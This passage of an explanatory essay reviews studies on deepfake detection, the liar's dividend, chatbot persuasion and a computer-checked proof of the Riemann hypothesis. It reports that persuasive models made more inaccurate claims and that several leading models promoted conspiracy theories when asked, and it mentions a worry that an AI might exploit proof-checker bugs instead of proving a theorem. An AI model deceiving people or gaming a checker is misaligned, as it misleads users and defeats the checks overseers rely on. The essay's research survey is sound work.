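Training helps people somewhat in detecting fakes. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, combined studies of fake faces and found that people were 62.2% accurate in experiments that tried to improve detection. They advise caution about what this means in practice. Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025), in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, reviewed attempts to improve detection and found mixed results.

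The signs people learn to look for may also go out of date. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026) cites an experiment that compared three kinds of training on faces from StyleGAN, an older program. All three made participants more accurate and more confident. But if a newer program no longer makes StyleGAN's typical flaws, people trained to look for them may become more confident without becoming more accurate. In the portrait experiment, about two thirds of participants said they had looked for a painting-like quality, which a better program could remove.

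Wanting to be right doesn't reliably help either. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) found that reminders to be accurate and information about deepfakes helped only sometimes and only somewhat. Participants often mistook a genuine video for a deepfake if it showed a politician from their own party in a scandal. Fake videos were about as credible as the same kind of misinformation in text or audio. However, an early version of the paper dates from 2021, so the fakes are years old.

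Outside the laboratory, people have context, such as the name of whoever posted a clip. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines comments on a tweet in Sudan that contained an AI-generated recording. Commenters mostly distrusted the tweet, but only 10.3% of comments mentioned AI. Far more (37%) attacked the source, and 15.1% expressed support for the person in the recording. Many commenters were thus right to distrust the tweet, but did so because it contradicted their politics. Someone who judges this way will also reject true reports from the other side, so context helps people tell true from false only if they judge a source by its record rather than its allegiance.

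Recognising a fake may not be enough to stop it from influencing people. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports an experiment in which deepfake clips reduced support for politicians even among viewers who suspected the clips were fake. Fact-checks did not undo all of the damage.

### Whether warnings make people better judges

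*Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a November 2023 experiment with 897 Canadian adults, randomly divided into three groups. One group watched a two-minute video about using ChatGPT and Midjourney to make political disinformation, another watched a similar video about making art, and the third watched no video. Everyone then saw eight news items, each a headline with a picture, and said whether the event had ever happened. Four items were genuine, and four were false and made with AI.

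The warning didn't make people better at telling real items from fake ones. The average d′ was 0.14 in the group that watched the disinformation video and 0.12 in the group that watched nothing, both close to guessing. But the odds that a participant called an item fake were 16% higher after the disinformation video, which raised the probability by about four percentage points. The researchers found no sign that this increase was limited to false items. The art video's effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

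The evidence for extra scepticism is modest. It comes from an analysis that treats about 7,200 answers as independent, although each person gave eight, so it probably looks more certain than it is. A separate measure of the general tendency to say "fake" showed no reliable difference between the groups. Eight items per person are also too few to rule out a small gain in discernment.

The video contained no advice on spotting fakes. Tulin and colleagues point to earlier research in which such advice reduced belief in genuine news but reduced belief in false news more, so people got better at telling the two apart. A warning that only describes the danger therefore probably won't help people tell true from false, but one that teaches them how to check a claim may.

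Suspicion can also hurt honest publishers. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI image. The choice of picture made little difference to average demand for the outlet's newsletter. But many people took the real photograph for an AI image, and among them demand and the outlet's perceived quality were both about 10 percentage points lower. The suspicion may not have caused the whole difference, because people who already disliked the outlet may have been quicker to suspect AI.

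Two experiments in *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust* found that news reports about misinformation made people trust news on social media less and news in print more. If that happens widely, more fakes could push readers towards better sources.

### What happened at the Süddeutsche Zeitung

Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, tested this with the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a respected German newspaper. The 17,199 participants each took one of two quizzes between 25 February and 9 March 2025. They reached the quiz through an email to subscribers or a pop-up on the newspaper's website, and about 94% were subscribers. For roughly 6,000 of them, the researchers could match quiz answers to site visits and subscriptions.

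A randomly chosen group of readers saw three pairs of pictures and had to say whether AI had made the left one, the right one, both or neither. A comparison group saw similar pairs of real pictures and had to say which countries they were taken in. Readers answered 88.4% of the country questions correctly but only 28% of the AI questions, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. The AI quiz therefore showed readers clearly how hard the task can be. Its pictures weren't meant to be a fair sample of AI images, so the 28% doesn't measure how well people usually do.

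The AI quiz increased readers' worry about misinformation by about 0.3 standard deviations. It also made them trust the news very slightly less, including the Süddeutsche Zeitung. Average trust in the newspaper fell by 0.02 points from about 2.9 on a scale from 0 to 3.

Yet in the first three days, the same readers' daily visits to the newspaper rose by 2.5% compared with those of the other group. After five days, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. The effect on subscriptions lasted longer. After five months, about 2.9% of the readers who took the AI quiz had cancelled, against 4.1% of the comparison group, according to a rough calculation from the published averages. Campante and colleagues followed subscriptions for 11 months and describe the gain in retention as lasting.

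### How trust can fall while demand rises

Readers can trust a newspaper less and want it more, because what matters to them is how it compares with the alternatives. In the researchers' model, each source gives a signal about the truth with some amount of error. AI adds an amount Δ (delta) to the error of an ordinary source, but only α × Δ to that of a newspaper that checks its pictures, where α (alpha) is between 0 and 1. The newspaper's advantage over the ordinary source is then:

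new advantage = old advantage + (1 − α) × Δ

Suppose the newspaper has an error of 1, an ordinary website has an error of 4, Δ is 4 and α is 0.25. The newspaper's error doubles to 2, so readers are right to trust it less. But the website's error rises to 8, so the newspaper's advantage grows from 3 to 6. A reader who thought an advantage of 3 wasn't worth the price of a subscription may now decide to pay.

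The effect disappears if α is 1, because the newspaper is then no better than anyone else at keeping fakes out. Demand can also fall if every source gets so unreliable that people give up on the news, which is why the model predicts growth only for newspapers that are trustworthy enough.

The experiment supports the model only for heavy readers who already trust the newspaper. Participants started with almost complete trust in it, and the quiz increased visits among heavy readers but not light ones. It didn't change how much readers said they would pay. Because the participants were so trusting, the experiment doesn't show how people who distrust the established media would respond. *It's All Fake News* (Rasul et al., 2025) describes how people who see misinformation in mainstream news may turn to alternative outlets. A warning about fakes could therefore push distrustful readers further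 from a newspaper, even if it brings loyal subscribers back.

It is also unclear how long the worry lasts. The researchers surveyed 1,683 people in February 2026 and found no effect on concern or trust. But they used a different sample, so the survey can't show whether the original readers had stopped worrying.

### Whether liars profit by calling real evidence fake

The liar's dividend is the benefit a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) measured it in five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022.

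Participants learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. Some watched the video and others read a transcript. In the main experiments, the politician then gave no response or dismissed the story, either by saying that nobody can know what is true when there is so much misinformation or by blaming his opponents and appealing to his supporters. The researchers had invented the dismissals and told participants so afterwards.

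| False claim, compared with silence | Support after a text report | Support after a video |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can know what is true | Up 0.17 standard deviations | No reliable change |
| His opponents are behind it | Up 0.21 standard deviations | No reliable change in 2021, up 0.14 in 2022 |

When the report is text, a false claim has a substantial effect for a single statement. In the first experiment, 44% of people who read the report and got no response said they wouldn't support the politician, compared with between 32% and 34% of those who read either false claim. Even members of the opposing party became less hostile.

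The false claims mostly failed against video, probably because people found it hard to believe that what they had just watched was fake. The exception came from the November 2022 experiment, which repeated the first one. By then only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22% in February 2021, so growing awareness may have made the claims more plausible. But the experiment also took place just after an election, when people may have been readier to defend their own side. Both experiments are too old to show how people respond to such claims about video now, after several years of AI-generated clips.

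It is less clear that AI has made lying more useful to politicians. In one experiment, Schiff and colleagues compared calling a true story misinformation with apologising for it and with plainly denying it. Calling it misinformation earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than apologising, but it wasn't reliably better than a plain denial, which politicians used against true stories long before AI existed. Plain denials may also work better now that people know about fakes, but the experiment couldn't test that. In a further experiment, a fact-check could cancel the benefit of lying.

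The false claims also didn't reduce trust in the media compared with silence. Trust was lower after the false claims than after an apology, possibly because a politician who apologises confirms that the journalists were right.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) tested video again in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*. In early 2024, their German-language study showed 182 people genuine footage of one of two American politicians slurring their words, with an allegation that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either a false claim that the video was a deepfake or an apology. They rated the politician's ability to lead at about 4.2 out of 7 after the lie and 3.0 after the apology. After the lie, they were also more inclined to think that someone had manipulated the video.

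This is evidence that the lie can work against video, but not that it works better than silence, which the earlier video experiments tested. An apology confirms that the politician was drunk, so it may have lowered the ratings by itself. This seems to matter, because the extra belief that the video was fake accounted for only 0.20 of the total difference of 1.22 points, or about a sixth. Most participants were students, and the politicians were unfamiliar foreigners, so the result may not apply to voters judging a politician they know well.

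### The long-run study that is missing

Most of these experiments lasted minutes, while Hinton's warning is about what happens when people live among fakes for years. The newspaper study followed people after a single quiz but didn't measure how their discernment changed. Tulin and colleagues ask for research that follows the same people over time, and Schiff and colleagues want to know whether repeated false claims wear down trust in the media.

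A better study would recruit people in several countries, including many who distrust the news, and follow them for two or three years. It would randomly assign them to regular warnings about fakes, regular lessons in checking sources, or unrelated material. Every three months, researchers would show participants new true and false items in text, sound and video. They would ask whether the event had happened, as in *Echoes of Doubt*. With consent, they would also record which news sources participants used and how often participants checked a claim.

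The number of people needed depends on the smallest change worth detecting. A common rule for comparing two groups is:

people per group ≈ 16 × (σ / δ)²

Here σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of discernment across people, and δ (delta) is the difference the study should detect. If σ is 20 percentage points and δ is 3 points, each group needs about 700 people to finish the study. If half drop out, the researchers have to recruit about 1,400 per group.

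Regular testing could make people better at spotting fakes, so the study would need new participants in every round to show how people without practice perform. Researchers also have to tell participants which items were false, and doing so every three months would amount to another warning. They could correct dangerous items immediately and harmless ones at the end of the study.

A newspaper could help recruit participants. *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* is the public registration of an experiment with about 150,000 subscribers of a large German news outlet. The researchers planned to randomly divide them into three groups and give one an article and a quiz on spotting deepfake videos. Surveying those groups repeatedly would supply some of the missing data, though only for people who already pay for news.

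Random assignment would show what warnings and lessons do. No experiment can keep its comparison group from seeing fakes in daily life, so changes in that group would show how well the public as a whole was telling true from false. If the group got worse at it, people would be losing the ability Hinton worried about. To find out whether AI was responsible, researchers would also have to compare places where people see many fakes with similar places where they see few.

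## Whether more capable AI persuades better and less truthfully

Hinton has suggested that AI could learn to manipulate people, which would connect his two warnings. If AI becomes more persuasive as it becomes more capable, and does so by making false claims, faster progress directly makes it harder for people to know what is true. Since 2024, about 100,000 people have taken part in experiments testing whether chatbots could change their minds or get them to act.

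### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* and later published in *Science*. They had 76,977 adults in the UK chat by text with one of 19 language models, which had instructions to win them over to a particular position on one of 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and people rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and afterwards. The researchers compared these participants with others who had no such conversation.

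The table shows what each change did to a model's persuasiveness and to the share of its claims that were accurate.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in initial training | Up 1.6 points | Up, if later training is the same |
| OpenAI's update of GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 | Up 3.5 points | Down 12.5 points |
| Choosing the reply that a second model predicts will persuade best (Llama models) | Up 2.3 points | Down 2.2 points |
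| Training on conversations that had worked well (Llama models) | No reliable change | Up 4.9 points |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | Up 2.3 points | Down 16 points for the updated GPT-4o |
| Information about the person | Up 0.4 points | Not reported |

Bigger models persuade better, but only slightly. At the 4.5-fold yearly growth in training computing power mentioned earlier, size alone would add about one point a year:

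1.6 × log₁₀(4.5) ≈ 1.0

Even this effect is hard to see among the models that companies had trained further with their own methods. The updated GPT-4o moved people's views by 11.8 points and Grok 3 by 9.1, although Grok 3 probably took about 12 times as much computing power to train.

Later training matters more, and since it also accounts for much of the recent progress in AI, persuasion could still rise along with capability. But developers outside the leading companies can also make persuasive models. Hackenburg and colleagues took a version of Meta's Llama small enough to run on a laptop and had a second model pick the best of at least 12 replies at each turn. Llama's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, which matched that of the older GPT-4o.

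Giving the models personal information did little to make them more persuasive, which is surprising given pessimists' worries about tailored messages. The models had people's initial opinions and their reasons, and in some conditions also facts such as age and political party. An assistant with access to years of someone's email could have much more information, so the result doesn't settle how persuasive such an assistant would be.

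### Why persuasive models were less accurate

The most persuasive models included a lot of information in their conversations. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. When told to use facts and evidence, the updated GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, but its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

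Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions. Such an AI would move people by 15.9 points. It would make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% in the average condition. By these figures, a listener would hear over three times as many accurate claims as usual (about 15 instead of 5) and seven times as many inaccurate ones (about 6.6 instead of 0.9).

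The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims, rather than the reason the AI persuades. When the researchers told a large Llama model to invent information, it became no more persuasive, though this is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the conditions, inaccurate claims didn't add to persuasion either, once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

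More capable AI doesn't have to be less truthful. Among models with identical later training, the larger ones were more accurate. Accuracy fell with methods that made models more persuasive, and this loss could outweigh the benefit of size. For example, GPT-4.5 made inaccurate claims more often than GPT-3.5, which was over two years older.

### Debate champions and professional fundraisers

A chatbot that can change minds may still be less persuasive than a skilled human persuader. In June 2026, some of the same researchers released *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint (a paper that hasn't yet passed a journal's review). They have since revised it and renamed it *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026).

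Participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals with an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Average change in agreement | AI's lead |
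|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

For the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This narrowed the gap a little, but the gap closed only when the researchers also made the AI write at the debaters' length and speed. Normally the AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54.

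This suggests that the AI of early 2026 wrote quickly and with an expert's skill, but that its arguments were no better, word for word, than a well-prepared champion's. Speed is an advantage in a text conversation, but more of it can't help much once the reader has as much text as she can take in. Over six or seven replies, the AI wrote about 1,900 words, which would take roughly eight minutes to read in a conversation of about 14 minutes.

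The researchers also measured behaviour by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI raised the share of people who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. But that study found no sign that the AI most effective at changing opinions also got the most people to act, so the results on opinions can't predict behaviour.

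The comparison with experts has not been reviewed, and it favours the AI in some ways. The experts had to type to strangers, and they couldn't paste in prepared text or use their voice or physical presence. An experienced politician, or a friend whom the listener already trusts, might do better. The experiments support the claim in the new title, which covers only text conversations.

### Chatbots that argue against conspiracy theories

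The same persuasive power can correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence over three rounds of conversation, while a comparison group discussed an unrelated topic with it. Belief fell by about 20% on average, for example from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale. The effect lasted at least two months and appeared even in people with deeply rooted beliefs.

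In 2026 *Science* warned readers, in Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, that Costello, Pennycook and Rand had applied their rules for screening participants inconsistently and that their public data contained stray rows. The corrected data they posted in September leave 2,044 people in the main analyses and still show a reduction of about 20%. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments of their own. The finding therefore looks sound despite the problems with the original data.

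Here the AI was both persuasive and accurate. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of its claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. *Just the facts*, an experiment with 1,297 people, varied the conversations in eight ways, and the persuasive effect persisted in most of them.

Old conspiracy theories, like the election falsehoods in the Brennan Center's tests, already have plenty of rebuttals. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot on newer ones, in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and shortly after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. According to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, the chatbot could counter theories that were still emerging, and it said when there was too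 little information to reach a conclusion. This is encouraging for someone who wants to check a new rumour, but the researchers had written careful instructions for the chatbot, which people who hear a rumour wouldn't normally have.

### Whether truth has an advantage

All of these chatbots argued against falsehoods. To find out whether truth itself helps, researchers have to give equally skilled persuaders opposite sides.

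There are reasons to expect either result. A true claim usually has more and better evidence behind it. But *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) points out that a liar can choose whatever sounds most convincing, regardless of the facts. If truth has little or no advantage, people could find a persuasive argument for any position they like.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) gives some evidence that truth has an advantage in debate. Models argued better for positions they had favoured beforehand, which the researchers take as a sign that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But the questions were matters of opinion, so a model's favoured answer wasn't necessarily true.

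In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested persuasion on factual claims. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each person to a model that argued for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The models were free to lie except where noted in the table.

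| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without its safety training | Up 13.6 points | Down 12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | Up 11.9 points | Down 12.9 points |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | Up 4.6 points | Down 11.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Up 23.2 points | Down 17.1 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Up 16.1 points | Down 25.3 points |
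| Grok 4 | Up 20.9 points | Down 18.5 points |

When models could lie, arguing for the truth did not consistently change people's beliefs more, on average, than arguing for a falsehood. In the first two experiments, people even rated the arguments for the conspiracy theory as stronger and more informative. People seem to judge an argument by how much evidence it appears to contain, because they can't check each claim during a conversation. Similarly, in a 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, people who had heard a higher share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

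Large changes in belief were more common when the AI argued against a false theory, a difference the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Many of the latter became only a little more open to the theory.

Truth also had a larger advantage in what participants were willing to post than in what they believed. In the experiment with the newer models, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. The proportion who said they would probably share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points after they heard the case against it. Hearing the case for it raised that proportion by less than nine points with any model, and the increase was never clearly distinguishable from chance. People may be more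 careful about what they tell others than about what they believe. However, these were mock posts that nobody published.

Corrections also worked. Afterwards, the researchers told the misled participants that the AI had deceived them, and had the AI rebut its own false claims. In the first experiment, people ended up believing the theory about six points less than at the start. Because the correction came last and with an admission of deception, this result doesn't fairly compare how persuasive truth and falsehood are. People misled by a chatbot in daily life get no such correction or admission.

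Truth had the clearest advantage when researchers limited what the AI could say. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its power to promote conspiracy theories by about two thirds, and hardly weakened its arguments against them. Part of the drop came from the 15% of these conversations in which it didn't argue for the theory, often because its own facts contradicted it. When researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to promote a theory, it mostly argued against it even without being told to stay accurate, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points.

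But accurate claims can still mislead. A model can mention that a government once ran a secret experiment and leave out everything that makes a second one unlikely. Even in the quarter of conversations where the AI's claims were most accurate, its arguments for a conspiracy theory raised belief in it by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. A fact-checker could therefore approve every sentence of a conversation that left someone believing something false.

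### From a paid conversation to public opinion

Researchers paid the people in these experiments for their attention. A campaign would have to persuade strangers to discuss housing policy with a chatbot for 15 minutes, and the difficulty of getting people's attention is the limit that Simon, Altay and Mercier stressed. This limit matters less for an assistant that people already use. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so whoever controls the chatbots already has an audience.

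Most of the effect also fades. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from their 2026 experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. There was also no detectable increase in charitable giving. A lasting change of two points is remarkable for a single chat, but small compared with the headline results.

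A rough estimate for the whole public is:

average change in opinion = share of people reached × average change per person reached

If one adult in 20 had such a conversation, average opinion would move by about 0.6 points at first and by 0.1 points several months later. That could matter in a very close referendum, but it wouldn't change public opinion much.

The estimate changes if people have many such conversations. Suppose each one adds 13 points, 40% of the accumulated effect survives a month, and someone has one conversation a month on the same issue. The effect right after each conversation would eventually settle at:

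13 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 22 points

People may also get bored, or reach the limit of how far they will change their minds, so that later conversations add much less. Nobody has tested whether this happens, and it is probably the most important missing fact about AI persuasion.

In daily life, people also hear the other side. If AI argues for a claim in one conversation and against it in another, the average effects in the table above would roughly cancel out, leaving the public no better informed but no closer to believing the falsehood. It would be more worrying if one side reached most of the audience, through coordinated AI accounts or a popular assistant.

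Control over the assistants therefore matters more than small differences in persuasive skill. When the researchers asked for conspiracy theories, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro promoted them in 88% to 97% of conversations, while GPT-5.2 did so in 21%. All four were leading models from large companies, so the difference came from how the companies trained them. A company's next update could make its model more or less likely to promote such theories. Companies don't have this control over the small models that anyone can download and train to persuade, though these have no ready audience.

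### What would show a ceiling

It isn't clear whether AI is still becoming more persuasive. In 2025, AI instructed to use facts and evidence moved people by an average of 10.6 points, and in the 2026 comparison with experts, AI moved people by about 13. Those experiments used different issues and included some older models, so they are weak evidence about the trend. On conspiracy theories, the three newer models that followed instructions moved people by 16 to 25 points, compared with about 12 for standard GPT-4o, but the participants were again different. Neither comparison shows growth nearly as fast as that of METR's time horizon.

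A direct test would give each new leading model the same issues, instructions and conversation length, with new participants from the same population. If scores on Epoch AI's index kept rising for two or three years while the persuasive effect stayed flat, that would be good evidence of a ceiling. Small changes in the effect would be hard to detect. If people's changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a difference of 1.6 points would take about 2,500 people per model, by the sample-size rule given earlier. Both of Hackenburg's larger teams recruited more people than that, but divided them among many conditions.

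The slowed-down AI offers an even better test. In 2026 it tied with coached champions when held to the same length and speed. If later models beat the champions under those conditions, their arguments will have become better as well as longer, and the reader's speed will no longer be an obvious limit. If later models still tie, human experts may already be close to the best possible with 50 words at a time.

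Researchers could test whether making AI more persuasive has to make it less accurate by training two copies of a model to change minds and penalising one of them for every inaccurate or misleading claim. Both copies would then argue for true and false positions. If the penalised copy was as persuasive as the other on true positions and much less persuasive on false ones, companies could make AI more persuasive without making it less truthful. The penalty would depend on people or programs being able to recognise misleading arguments, a difficulty that also affects models trained to satisfy human judges.

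## Whether claims beyond human expertise can be checked

People are bad at spotting a misleading argument in a subject they don't understand, so they need some other way to test it. In mathematics, a computer can test it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He published a four-page note rather than a paper, along with about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A day later, the groups that maintain Lean and its mathematics library declared the proof correct, although nobody could have read it in that time.

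The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is the sum:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. Riemann proposed that these other points all have a real part of 1/2.

If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they can be. A standard formula estimates that there are 78,628 primes below a million, and the hypothesis implies that this estimate is off by no more than about 550. The actual count is 78,498. A computer can count the primes below a million, but it can't check every number this way, which is why mathematicians wanted a proof. Maier (2026) writes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that thousands of published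 results assume the hypothesis.

### What computers and people checked

A Lean proof consists of steps so small that a program called the kernel can test each one against fixed logical rules. If the kernel works properly and accepts every step, the conclusion follows from the axioms, whoever or whatever wrote the proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains how this differs from having one AI check another's work. Claude is statistical and can make things up, whereas the kernel is an older kind of software that applies its rules literally.

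A computer can't tell whether a formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The real theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. In the proof-checking software Lean, the natural numbers include 0, so carelessly writing "natural numbers" makes the statement false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement. A mistake that turned a hard problem into an easy one would be more dangerous, because an AI could then give a valid proof of the easy version.

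For the Riemann hypothesis, the statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had examined it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it more than a year before the proof, so Alpöge couldn't have worded it to suit his argument. In ordinary notation it reads:

if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not 1 or one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2

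Volunteers then had to confirm that the code proved this statement and had no hidden gaps. An author can leave a gap by marking a step "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, or by adding an assumption as an axiom. Anyone could "prove" the Riemann hypothesis in one line by making it an axiom. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) found that Alpöge's five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. His copy of Mathlib was also identical to the official one, which rules out an undisclosed change to the definition of the zeta function.

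As a further precaution, volunteers wrote the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib. Two independent tools compared it with the statement Alpöge's code had proved and found that the two matched, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people also compiled the code and got the same file of raw proof steps.

The table shows how far Sutherland's tests of those steps had got by late evening on 20 November.

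| Checker | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's own kernel | Each of the 175,187 files separately | Accepted all of them |
| lean4lean | Each file separately | Accepted all of them, five only after he raised a limit on computing steps |
| nanoda, written in another programming language | The whole proof | Accepted it in 28 minutes |
| con-leche | The whole proof | Accepted it in about 3 minutes |
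| Lean's own kernel | The whole proof in one run | Still running |

It isn't clear when the last of these tests finished. The joint statement of 21 November lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the raw proof, but Maier reports that the kernel's run on the whole proof had produced no result by the next morning. This uncertainty matters little, because the same kernel had already accepted every file individually and other checkers had accepted the whole proof.

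Several proof checkers are necessary because each is software and can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, after AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI would exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, though Breitner has not seen one do so unless someone asked it to.

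But several checkers, like several AI assistants, could all make the same mistake, for example if Lean's logic is flawed. Breitner therefore wrote con-leche, which comes with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided ordinary set theory is consistent. He had only just finished it when Alpöge made his announcement.

### A proof that nobody understood

Enter.co reports that the mathematician Daniel Litt called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said no human understood it yet. Alpöge himself admitted in his note that he had not mastered large parts of the argument.

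In 2018 Michael Atiyah, who had won both of the most prestigious prizes in mathematics, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a five-page paper that relied on another, unpublished one. Gizmodo's *Mathematicians Skeptical of Supposed Million-Dollar Proof* quotes Litt as calling it "incorrect, or at best far from complete". Experts could judge Atiyah's proof quickly because it was so short. In 2026 they were able to judge one that was far too long to read, and the author's reputation hardly mattered.

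People took Alpöge's word for the length of the written proof, because no program could test it and they couldn't see the manuscript. His note put it at over 250,000 pages, a figure that Mint (2026) and others repeated. On 23 November he said this had been a joke, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages. The joke did not affect the proof itself, because nobody had needed to take his word that it was correct.

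On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions, again written by Claude. One has about 300,000 lines and is easier to read, and the other has about 76,000, a cut of 99.6%. Both prove the same five theorems. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that volunteers had removed only about 8% by deleting unused parts, and that their version never compiled. Sernau's team also replaced some of the arguments.

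The shorter code makes the proof easier to study and check. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud machine, while the new versions take one or two hours on a 12-core computer with 24 gigabytes of memory. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished his own check of the compact version on 26 November and found no errors.

Understanding the proof takes longer. Sernau acknowledges in notes on the code that no mathematician has read all of it. Rubinstein has written a 265-page account of the ideas with help from several AI systems, but parts of the argument are still missing. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* mentions two attempts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, to reconstruct the proof in ordinary mathematical language. AI did much of the work on both, and nobody has independently reviewed either in full.

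The $1 million prize also requires more than a computer check. The Clay Mathematics Institute won't consider a solution until a qualifying outlet has published it, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge had not published a paper by the end of November, so he can't receive the prize before late 2028.

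The delay is reasonable if the prize is for adding to what mathematicians understand. The kernel's output reveals almost nothing about why the hypothesis is true, because it is the same single word whether the proof contains an idea that could transform mathematics or only a tedious calculation. Someone who only wants to know whether the hypothesis is true has little reason to wait two years.

### Why most mathematical claims are harder to check

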